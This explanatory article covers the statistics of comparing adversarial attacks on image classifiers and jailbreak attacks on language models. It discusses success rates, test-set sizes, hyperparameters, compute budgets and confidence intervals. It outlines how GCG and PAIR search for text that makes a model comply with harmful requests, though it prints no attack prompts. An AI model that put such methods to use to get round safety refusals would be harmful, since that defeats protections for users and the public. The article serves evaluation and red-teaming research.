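# Comparing adversarial attack methods: statistical significance, test-set size and hyperparameter settings

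## What is measured when two attacks are compared?

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for an input on which a machine-learning model makes a mistake. Researchers use attacks to find weaknesses and to test defences. They need to know which attack is strongest because a defence that withstands only weak ones may offer no real protection. New attacks appear steadily, and the paper that introduces one usually reports that it beats older ones. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object that these results come from different experimental set-ups, with different settings and amounts of computation.

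An image classifier is a model that assigns a label to a picture. If it correctly labels a photograph of a cat, an attack can shift each pixel by an amount too slight for a person to notice and cause the classifier to label the photograph "dog". Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define the altered image $x'$ as one that the classifier misclassifies and whose distance from the original, $\|x'-x\|$, is small. A common limit on the distance is 8/255 per pixel value, which means that no value may move by more than eight on the usual scale of 256 levels.

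A language model's input is text. If a chat model refuses to help set up a phishing website, an attack rewords the request or adds something to it so that the model complies. People usually call this a jailbreak. It has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers have not agreed on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model, and that in practice they rank models by how well the models withstand a suite of existing attacks. These rankings depend on the attacks used, which is one more reason to find out how good each attack is.

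Comparing attacks also requires a way to decide whether each attack has worked. For images this is trivial, since a program compares two labels. For language models it requires a judge, which may be a person, a simple search for refusal phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function $J$ that takes the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

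### Success rates and their image counterparts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which the judge records a success, where a test case is one image or one request. Many attacks on language models get several tries at each request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for $n$ requests with up to $K$ responses each:

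$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the responses to request } i \text{ has } J = 1\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because this is the fraction of goals the attacker reaches, not the fraction of attempts that succeed. An attack that fails 99 times on a request and succeeds on the hundredth try scores the same on that request as one that succeeds on the first.

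For images the rate depends on how far the attack may move the pixels. Write $d_x$ for the size of the change with which the attack fools the classifier on image $x$, and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. Then Cinà and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[d_x \le \varepsilon\right]$$

Robust accuracy is $1-\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)$, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, which may change each image by at most $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals ordinary accuracy, because images that the classifier already mislabels count as successes that needed no change. A lower robust accuracy is worse for the classifier and better for the attack.

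Some image attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, rather than working within a fixed limit. Papers on these attacks usually report the mean or median perturbation size. The median is the $\varepsilon$ at which the attack succeeds on half the images.

Success rate at a fixed limit and median size of change can rank two attacks differently. Suppose attack A needs changes of 2, 3, 4, 10 and 12 levels to succeed on five images, and attack B needs 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. At a limit of eight levels, A succeeds on three images and B on all five, but A has the smaller median change, 4 levels against 7. Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring robust accuracy over the whole range of $\varepsilon$. They compare the area under an attack's curve with the area under the curve obtained by taking, for each image, the best result of any attack in the benchmark. They call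 the resulting score optimality, and 100% means that no other attack found a smaller change on any image.

### Why some papers compare a loss instead

Most of these attacks work by minimising a loss, a number that stands in for success. Attacks can therefore be compared on the loss itself, without a judge. *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, does this in part of its experiments. The target is a string of ten randomly chosen tokens (the units of text that a language model handles), and the loss is higher when the model assigns that string a lower probability. Random strings have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so a lower loss reflects a better search. The loss also distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, whereas a success rate records both as zero.

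A low loss does not always mean a successful attack. Beyer and colleagues observe that a model can produce the whole target string, typically a phrase of agreement, and then give a safe answer. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of image defences, where some losses were such poor proxies for success that an attack could fail even with a perfect optimiser. Of the three published attacks in one of *Claudini*'s comparisons, the one with the lowest loss on the query used for development (0.01) had the lowest success rate on 40 held-out queries (30%). Loss on the held-out queries did rank the attacks in the same order as their success rates. So comparing losses gives decent evidence about optimisers, provided the losses come from cases not used in development, but rather indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

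### Settings and budgets

A hyperparameter is a setting of the attack that somebody chooses before it runs. The standard iterative attack on images, projected gradient descent, shows why these matter. It starts at a random point within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image. It then computes the direction $g$ in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, and pulls the image back if the step has left the permitted region:

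$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}(x_i + \alpha\, g_i)$$

After $N$ steps it stops. The step size $\alpha$ and the number of steps $N$ are both hyperparameters.

Suppose an attack takes ten steps and can change each pixel by up to eight levels in either direction, a range of sixteen. With a step size of 0.1, no pixel can end up more than one level from where it started, so most of the range is out of reach. With a step size of 2, a pixel can cross the whole range. With a step size of 16, every step moves each pixel to one edge of the range or the other, so the attack can't reach the values in between. The algorithm is the same in all three cases, but its success rate will generally differ.

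An attack's default settings are the values that come with its code or appear in its original paper, while tuned settings are ones a researcher has found by searching, for a particular target and budget. Cinà and colleagues used the defaults for every attack they ran, apart from adjustments needed to fit their limit on computation. But defaults can differ between implementations of the same attack. The original code for APGD, a refinement of projected gradient descent, makes one random start per image, while one popular library makes five. On small images, under one of the distance measures, the original version reached an optimality of 90.9% and the library's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues point to the extra starts as a key difference, since these used up the allowed computation before the attack could look for smaller changes to the image.

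The attack budget is the amount of computation an attack may use on each test case. Papers on images also call $\varepsilon$ a "perturbation budget", which is confusing because $\varepsilon$ limits how far the input may move, not how much computation is used to move it. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 passes through the model, counting both forward passes, which give the model's answer, and backward passes, which give the gradient. An attack that makes one of each per step can therefore take 1,000 steps.

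The choice of unit makes a great difference when comparing attacks on language models. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports the compute used by attacks on Llama 3.1 8B in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic operations. One step of GCG, a widely used attack that searches for text to append to a request, takes about $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, while sampling a 256-token response takes $3.8\times10^{12}$. An attacker could therefore sample more than 80 responses with the compute that one GCG step uses.

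Sampling more responses also raises the success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when $p$ is 1%, this chance rises to about 60% for 90 tries, with no improvement in the attack itself. Comparing two attacks at equal numbers of steps, or of responses, may therefore be very unfair. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing the other.

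The target model has settings too, such as its system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. Nguyen and colleagues treat an attack success rate as the joint result of these settings, the attack's hyperparameters and the judge.

### Where chance comes in

Repeating the same comparison will give different numbers, for several reasons. The 50 requests in a test set are a sample of the many that the researcher could have used, and another 50 might be easier. The attack may start from a random point, and on a borderline image some starting points succeed where others fail. A language model normally samples its response, so it can refuse an altered prompt once and comply with the same prompt a minute later. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time. Many researchers make language models do the same by always taking the most probable next token,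 but Beyer and colleagues object that chatbots in real use do not work that way.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study of language-model benchmarks in general, sorts such effects into data noise, which comes from the draw of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a given question. The variances add:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

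The same split applies to attacks, where the random start counts as part of the prediction variation. Rerunning an experiment on the same requests shows only that part of the total. If an attack always succeeds on half of all possible requests and never on the rest, its measured rate on 50 requests will typically miss the true 50% by about 7 percentage points, and every rerun on those 50 requests will give the same wrong figure. If the attack instead has an even chance on every request, a single run still typically misses by about 7 points, but the average of 100 reruns misses by only about 0.7.

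Resampling answers is worth doing to reduce variance, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, but it cannot make up for a small test set. Wang criticises error bars based only on repeated runs because they leave out the variation that comes from which questions were sampled.

### Sampling error and bias

If one attack scores 0.65 and another 0.40, the claim that the first is better goes beyond those scores. As Chouldechova and colleagues argue, it uses the observed rates as estimates of true rates over requests that nobody has tried, and those estimates can be wrong in two ways. Sampling error is the chance difference between a measured rate and the true one, and it shrinks with more test cases. Bias is an error in one direction that adding test cases does not reduce.

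In an invented example, a new attack, A, succeeds on 30 of 50 test cases, and an older attack, B, succeeds on 24. The paper reports an improvement of 12 percentage points, from 48% to 60%.

Both attacks may have the same true success rate of 54%. Each would then average 27 successes in 50 cases, with a typical chance deviation of three or four. A had 30 successes and B had 24, each three away from that average, so chance could easily explain the difference. B might well do better than A on another 50 cases.

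Or perhaps the rates of 60% and 48% are exactly right for the settings in the paper, but the authors tried a dozen step sizes for A and left B at its default. With a well-chosen step size, B would have reached 63%. Testing on 5,000 cases would confirm the reported rates to within a point or two, but the conclusion that A is the stronger algorithm would still be false. If anything, the larger test set does harm, because it makes the false conclusion look precise. If the question were instead which attack works better with its default settings, the 48% would involve no error. Whether a default setting introduces bias depends on what the comparison claims. This bias tends to favour the new attack, because its authors know it best and have most reason to tune it. *Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned defaults risk overstating what a new attack contributes.

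The judge can also bias a comparison in a way that a larger test set doesn't fix. If A tends to elicit rambling replies that the judge mistakes for compliance, A's success rate will be overestimated by the same amount, on average, on 5,000 cases as on 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which language-model judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the unusual outputs that attacks produce.

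A report that attack A beats attack B leaves open whether A would still lead on new test cases and whether it would still lead if both attacks were set up equally well. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 requests and do not claim that the differences they observed are statistically significant, so new requests might change the order. Two of the attacks also swapped places on the same requests when the researchers changed how many responses and parallel searches each was allowed.

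## How small are the test sets, and how often is uncertainty reported?

The invented example above used 50 test cases, which is realistic for attacks on language models. Researchers usually take their requests from a public dataset, and most of these datasets are small. Beyer and colleagues put the typical size at 100 to 500 harmful requests, and list twelve datasets in common use:

| Dataset | Harmful requests | Remarks |
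|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | Some developers' rules permit some of them |
| HarmfulQA | over 1,000 | Highly repetitive |
| AdvBench | 520 | |
| HarmBench | 400 | |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | |
| DangerousQ | 200 | |
| HarmfulQ | 200 | |
| XSTest | 200 | Ambiguous requests |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | Overlaps with AdvBench |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 50 | |
| PromptEngineering | 40 | |

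The number of different requests is even smaller. AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, and Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset that earlier researchers had adopted to remove these. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests, because an attack that works on one rewording will probably work on the others. Pooling datasets also helps less than their combined size suggests, because some requests appear in more than one dataset.

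Many papers test on only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. Researchers usually do this to save computation, focus on harder requests or drop badly written ones, and they often don't document which requests they kept. This makes it hard to compare papers. If one paper reports a 60% success rate on 50 hard requests and another reports 70% on 50 ordinary ones, the first attack may well be stronger.

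Papers from 2026 still use small test sets. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests, so each request shifts the result by two percentage points. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks on the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, and later tested a few of those attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences with 100 jailbreak prompts.

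Some of these papers also report much larger numbers, which count evaluation records or responses rather than prompts. Pratap and colleagues have 13,800 evaluation records, but only 100 prompts. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on 5,269,564 responses, which came from ten attacks on 25 models using just 300 requests. Those responses are good evidence about how the judges differ on those 300 requests, but far weaker evidence about untested requests than their number suggests.

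Large test sets are easier to use in image research. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, comes with 10,000 test images, and running an image classifier takes little compute compared with running a large language model. But some image attacks also need a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked defences whose gradients were missing or useless. Their attack estimated the gradient by changing the image slightly in random directions and measuring how the output changed, which takes two model evaluations per direction at every step.

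### What one test case costs

The main reason for small test sets is the cost of each case. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single request. These figures correspond to 500 steps. In each step, one backward pass shows which changes to the text look promising, and 512 forward passes try out 512 candidates. (The same researchers describe 250 steps as the default for their own experiments, which would halve the bill.)

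At $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOPs per step, the figure given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, 500 steps take about $1.7\times10^{17}$ FLOPs. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, a round number chosen for illustration, would need nearly half an hour to run one attack on one model with one choice of settings for a single request. It would need 23 hours for 50 requests and ten days for all of AdvBench.

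PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request sent to another, takes less compute than GCG but still a substantial amount. It needs up to 60 replies each from the model that writes the attacks, the target and the judge. A model makes one forward pass for each token it writes, so at 500 tokens per reply the attacker and the target together need up to 60,000 passes per request. GCG needs 256,000, and the difference in compute is larger than these counts suggest, because a pass that adds one token to a reply normally takes much less compute than a pass that reads a whole candidate prompt. Beyer and colleagues offer the counts only as a rough indication of compute.

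The number of queries also multiplies with the number of attacks and models. Luo and Han allowed each attack between 5 and 80 queries per request, depending on its type. For 19 attacks, six models and 100 requests, the maximum is about 340,000 queries, and doubling the test set would double it. Some of the models are billed per query, and Luo and Han give this expense as one reason for leaving out the most advanced commercial models.

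A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can enlarge the test set only by giving up something else, such as an attack, a model or some of the effort spent on each case. Nguyen and colleagues limited both the number of cases and the effort spent on each. Their version of PAIR could draw at most nine responses from the target per request, compared with 60 in Beyer and colleagues' count. A researcher who weakens every attack in order to test 500 requests reduces sampling error but may add bias.

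Cost is not the only reason for using small test sets. According to Beyer and colleagues, companies with large internal test sets also report results on the small public ones so that outsiders can compare the results with academic work.

### How often papers report uncertainty

Small test sets would mislead fewer readers if papers reported the uncertainty in their results. Beyer and colleagues write that safety evaluations rarely report it, but they don't give a count of those that do.

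*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a related kind of paper, those that introduce a language model benchmark or substantially change an existing one. Of the 445 papers reviewed, all from leading conferences, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because it rests on human coding. Two reviewers separately coded each of 46 papers, and their average agreement over all the questions was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

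The rate among attack papers may be higher or lower than 16%. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) covers a more relevant sample. It checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. But missing uncertainty estimates were not among the nine, so the review doesn't show how often attack papers report uncertainty.

A missing interval does not make a result false. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions against reading the 16% as proof that all reported differences are noise. It concludes only that many comparisons lack the analysis that strong claims would need. Some of the differences would easily hold up under that analysis.

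Individual papers can illustrate the range of practice, though a handful can't show how common each practice is. In their main table, Luo and Han report success rates to two decimal places, such as 44.00%, without uncertainty intervals. With 100 requests, every rate is a whole number of percentage points, so the decimals add no information. They used these rates to choose which attacks to include in the next stage of their study.

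Nguyen and colleagues give no intervals either, but they say that they did not repeat the complete experiment and recommend that readers treat differences reported without such repeats as descriptive. Pratap and colleagues use only 100 prompts, yet they report significance tests and Wilson intervals, a type of confidence interval for a rate. So a small test set doesn't prevent researchers from reporting uncertainty, and if anything gives them a reason to.

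### Why a fixed seed doesn't settle the matter

The conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist that includes whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. To answer "Yes", authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also say which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the random starting point or the choice of test data. Otherwise, readers may not notice that error bars from reruns leave out variation from the choice of test cases.

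Li, He and colleagues (2025) answered "No" to the question about error bars. *AdvAD* introduces an image attack designed to make changes too small to see, and reports an average success rate of 99.9% against four classifiers, 17.3 percentage points above earlier attacks of the kind. One figure includes a confidence interval, but it concerns a theoretical bound. For the other experiments, Li and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to obtain error bars from multiple runs, and that their method gives consistent results when the random seed is fixed.

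The first explanation is reasonable for variation between runs, since five runs take five times as much compute as one. But it doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which can be estimated without rerunning the attack, using only the number of images and the number of successes. For example, Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 cases give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

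The point about the seed is weaker, because repeating an attack with the same seed does not show what would have happened with a different one. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. If two researchers use the same seed, images and software, the attack starts from the same noise and should produce the same altered images. This helps others check the result and track down errors.

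Suppose a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and gets 57 heads with seed 1. Every rerun with seed 1 will also give 57 heads, because the seed determines the tosses, while seed 2 might give 46. Someone who reran the program a thousand times with seed 1 might wrongly conclude from the identical results that the coin lands heads 57% of the time, with no uncertainty.

Giving two attacks the same random seed doesn't mean chance affects them equally. One attack may use its first random number to pick a starting image and the other to pick a search direction, so a number that helps one won't necessarily help the other.

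How much this matters depends on the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeds on 99.9% of images would probably have much the same success rate with another seed, but the rate for an attack that succeeds half the time, often by a narrow margin, could change by several percentage points.

### The case for small test sets

Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets, but they also present the opposing case. Its best argument is that small samples are enough to detect large effects. As an example, they cite a 2025 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to a particular model can reach very high success rates.

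One image-classification defence that Uesato and colleagues examined had 75% accuracy on altered images in its original evaluation, but their stronger attack reduced this to 0%. If the true accuracy under the new attack were still 75%, the classifier would get ten images in a row wrong with probability $0.25^{10}$, less than one in a million. Ten images would therefore have been enough to show that the old attack was too weak. Testing thousands would have made the estimate more precise without changing the conclusion.

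This defence works only when the effect is large, so it doesn't cover a paper whose new attack leads by five points on 50 requests. It also applies more naturally to the claim that an attack breaks a model than to the claim that it beats another good attack, since two good attacks may both succeed on most requests, which limits how far apart their success rates can be.

Small test sets also make experiments faster. With GCG, 50 requests take about 13 million forward passes, and the whole of AdvBench takes about 133 million. A university group that had to run all of AdvBench for every idea would try far fewer ideas, and some groups could not take part at all. Most ideas fail, and a researcher who only needs to know whether one is worth pursuing can accept a wide margin of error.

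Careful selection can also make a small test set more useful. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Polo and colleagues in which 100 carefully selected questions reliably approximated language models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with over 15,000 questions. Bean and colleagues likewise argue that a small, well-sampled dataset can measure what it is meant to measure better than a large one.

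But the MMLU result may not carry over well to attacks. Picking 100 representative questions requires knowing how models perform on the rest, and researchers had plenty of such results for MMLU. For attacks, they would first have to run many attacks on a large set, which is the work they hoped to avoid. A new type of attack might also succeed on different requests, so a subset chosen using older attacks would no longer be representative. Most of the datasets in the table have no more than a few hundred requests to begin with. In practice, the subsets are often just the first 100 requests or an unexplained selection.

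Beyer and colleagues also mention the argument that machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. Image generation, for instance, improved enormously while researchers were criticising its standard metrics. This is a fair reply to the claim that noisy comparisons stop research, but it is less helpful to someone choosing an attack now, because a field can progress overall while many of its individual rankings are wrong.

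### Who pays for a small subset

The main reply to the argument that small subsets save resources is that they create more work for other researchers. If a paper reports results on its own 50 requests, later researchers can't compare their attack with those numbers unless they use the same 50. Otherwise, they have to rerun the older attacks on their own selection, and sometimes reimplement them or retrain the defended models. Beyer and colleagues argue that the field as a whole ends up using more resources.

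If ten papers each rerun the same three older attacks on their own 50 requests, that makes 1,500 attack runs. Running the three attacks once on all 400 HarmBench requests takes 1,200, and all ten papers could use the results, but only if they share a target model, a judge and an implementation. Models change quickly, so some reruns are unavoidable whatever the dataset. Still, an agreed subset would take no more resources to run than an improvised one, so limited resources are not a reason to improvise.

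If a paper does not list the requests it used, readers also cannot be sure that a defended model was not trained on them. Such training would make the model look more robust than it is.

Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset come with a small, fixed development split, on which researchers could try out ideas, test the parts of a method separately and discard what fails. Headline claims would require the full set. Researchers would keep most of the speed of small experiments, and even their preliminary results would be comparable because everyone would use the same requests.

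The proposers acknowledge the danger that readers and reviewers will come to accept results on the development split as good enough. Authors would then have little reason to run the full set, where an attack's lead might disappear. Beyer and colleagues want the documentation to state which claims each set can support, and reviewers to insist on the full set for the main claims. This relies heavily on reviewers, who have so far accepted papers with 40 or 50 test cases. The full set would also have to be large enough to separate attacks of similar strength, and it is far from clear that 400 requests are enough.

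## How uncertain is a success rate, and what does doubling the test set change?

Whether 400 requests are enough depends on how far a measured success rate typically is from the true rate, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra.

Let $p$ be the true success rate, meaning the chance that the attack succeeds on a test case drawn at random from all those the researcher could have used. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average score is $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above this average and happens with probability $p$. A failure lies $p$ below it and happens with probability $1-p$. The variance of one score, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

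$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

When cases are independent their variances add, so the number of successes in $n$ cases has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number of successes by $n$ to get a rate divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true rate of 50% and 50 cases, this comes to 7.1 percentage points, the "about 7 points" in the earlier examples. At a true rate of 90%, it is 4.2 points. If the attack runs once on each case, the formula covers both the random choice of cases and the randomness of the attack and the model. It requires the cases to be independent, which near-duplicate requests are not.

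### From a standard error to an interval

When $n$ is large, the measured rate follows roughly a bell curve around the true rate (this is the central limit theorem) and lands within 1.96 standard errors of it about 95% of the time. Nobody knows $p$, so the usual method puts the measured rate $\hat p$ in its place. This gives the normal interval, also known as the Wald interval:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

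In the invented example, attack A succeeded on 30 of 50 requests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 46.4% to 73.6%. Attack B succeeded on 24, which gives an interval of 34.2% to 61.8%. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew 50 requests and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

If an attack succeeds on all 50 cases, $1-\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never fail. An attack with a true rate of 98% will succeed on all 50 cases in 36% of experiments, since $0.98^{50} = 0.36$. With 49 successes, the interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which is above the highest possible rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition for this: the interval passes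 0% or 100% when the rate of successes or of failures is below $1/(1+n/z^2)$, where $z=1.96$. For 50 cases that threshold is 7.1%, so the interval passes 100% when there are one, two or three failures.

The trouble comes from computing the standard error at the measured rate. The Wilson interval, from 1927, computes it at each candidate for the true rate instead. It includes every $p$ that satisfies

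$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving this quadratic for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

For 50 successes in 50 the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2) = 50/53.84$, or 92.9%, and the upper end is 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each number of successes instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the success rate at which the attack would have a 2.5% chance of achieving at least as many successes as observed, and its upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of achieving at most that many. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the lower end $p$ solves $p^{50}=0.025$, which again gives 92.9%. For $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, software computes the ends as quantiles of the beta distribution,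 $B(0.025;\, s,\, n-s+1)$ and $B(0.975;\, s+1,\, n-s)$.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 46.4% to 73.6% | 46.2% to 72.4% | 45.2% to 73.6% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 89.4% to 99.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |

The Clopper–Pearson figures for 75 of 150 come from Beyer and colleagues, and the rest of the table is calculated. The choice of method hardly matters for success rates near 50%, but it matters a lot near 0% or 100%. For a true rate of 98% and 50 cases, the normal interval contains the true rate in 64% of experiments, Wilson's in 92% and Clopper–Pearson's in 98%. For a true rate of 50%, the figures are 93.5%, 93.5% and 96.7%. None is exactly 95% because the number of successes must be a whole number.

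Simulations over many sample sizes and rates support this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the normal interval's coverage was consistently below 95%, while Clopper–Pearson's was almost always above it, with somewhat wider intervals. The coverage of Wilson's interval was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest value was 89%, for 11 cases and a true success rate of 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson's interval for success-or-failure data, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes it for the success rates of AI agents that operate computers.

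### What doubling buys

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so doubling the test set divides it by 1.41 and makes the confidence interval 29% narrower. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases. The values in the following table are calculated for a success rate of 50%, except for the last column, which gives the power of a comparison between attacks that succeed 50% and 60% of the time.

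| Cases per attack | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | Power, 50% against 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 13.9 points | 17% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 30% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 52% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 82% |

Going from 50 cases to 100 reduces the half-width by four percentage points. Going from 200 to 400 reduces it by only two and takes four times as much extra computing. At the illustrative speed used earlier for GCG, the first increase adds about a day of computing and the second adds almost four days.

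Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. The last column is for an unpaired test, which uses only the two success rates and treats the two sets of results as independent. (If both attacks ran on the same cases, a paired test can usually do better.) The variances of the two rates add, so the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

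With 100 cases per attack and true success rates of 60% and 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is 7.0 points. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points. Because the true gap is only 10 points, the observed gap reaches that threshold only if chance adds at least 3.7 points, or about half a standard error, which happens about 30% of the time.

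A researcher with 50 cases per attack would thus miss a real ten-point lead about five times in six. A non-significant result at this size is therefore very weak evidence that the attacks are equally good. The observed gap must reach about 20 points to count as significant with 50 cases, so any experiment that detects a true ten-point lead will report it as roughly twice its real size.

An 80% chance of detecting the ten-point lead, 60% against 50%, takes about 385 cases per attack. A five-point lead, 55% against 50%, takes about 1,560, and almost none of the commonly used datasets are that large. Fewer cases are needed for the same lead when both rates are close to 0% or both are close to 100%, because the standard errors are smaller there. With 100 cases per attack, the chance of detecting a lead of 95% against 85% is about 67%, compared with 30% for 60% against 50%.

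Beyer and colleagues give a real example that compares two models rather than two attacks. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2024 that the company's o1 model was better than its competitors both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, o1 responded properly to about 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 222 (Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring a published figure). The gap of 4 points is 1.55 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so the public data alone did not establish that o1 was better at answering harmless requests. If the true rates matched the measured ones, a test with 250 requests would have had only about a 34% chance of detecting the difference, and about 800 requests would have been needed for an 80% chance. Beyer and colleagues still consider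 the original conclusion sound, because OpenAI had also tested on larger internal datasets.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller of Anthropic calculates a similar figure for language-model benchmarks in general. Under fairly favourable assumptions, including a paired comparison and no randomness in the answers, a benchmark needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. He suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions.

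### More cases or more repeats?

A researcher who can run an attack 100 times could use 100 requests once each or 50 requests twice each. Repeating requests reduces only part of the variance, but good new requests are hard to write.

That part is what Wang calls prediction noise, or within-case variance. Data noise, the between-case variance in the chance of success, remains. If the researcher runs each of $n$ cases $m$ times and averages all the results, then

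$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{between-case variance}}{n} + \frac{\text{within-case variance}}{nm}$$

Suppose the success rate is 50%, so the total variance of a single run is 0.25, of which 0.15 is between cases and 0.10 is within cases. Running 100 cases once gives a variance of 0.0025 and a standard error of 5.0 points. Running 50 cases twice gives $0.003+0.001=0.004$ and a standard error of 6.3 points. Even a million runs on each of the 50 cases would leave the between-case contribution of 0.003. The standard error would then be 5.5 points, still larger than from running 100 cases once.

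Repeats help more when most of the variance is within cases. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the between-case variance is 1/12 and the within-case variance is 1/6. A second answer to every question cuts the total variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions would halve it. Six answers per question cut it by five-ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. In another of his examples, a paired comparison on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5, a large gain for a researcher who has no more questions to use.

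Repeating a whole GCG search takes as much compute as attacking a new request, so attacking a new request is normally the better use of that compute. By the FLOP counts given earlier, sampling ten responses to a prompt that the search has already found takes about 0.02% of the compute of a 500-step search, so there is little reason not to sample them. However, averaging over these responses reduces only the randomness of the model's responses, not that of the search. The researcher also has to average them, because counting a request as a success if any of the ten responses is harmful measures a different and higher rate.

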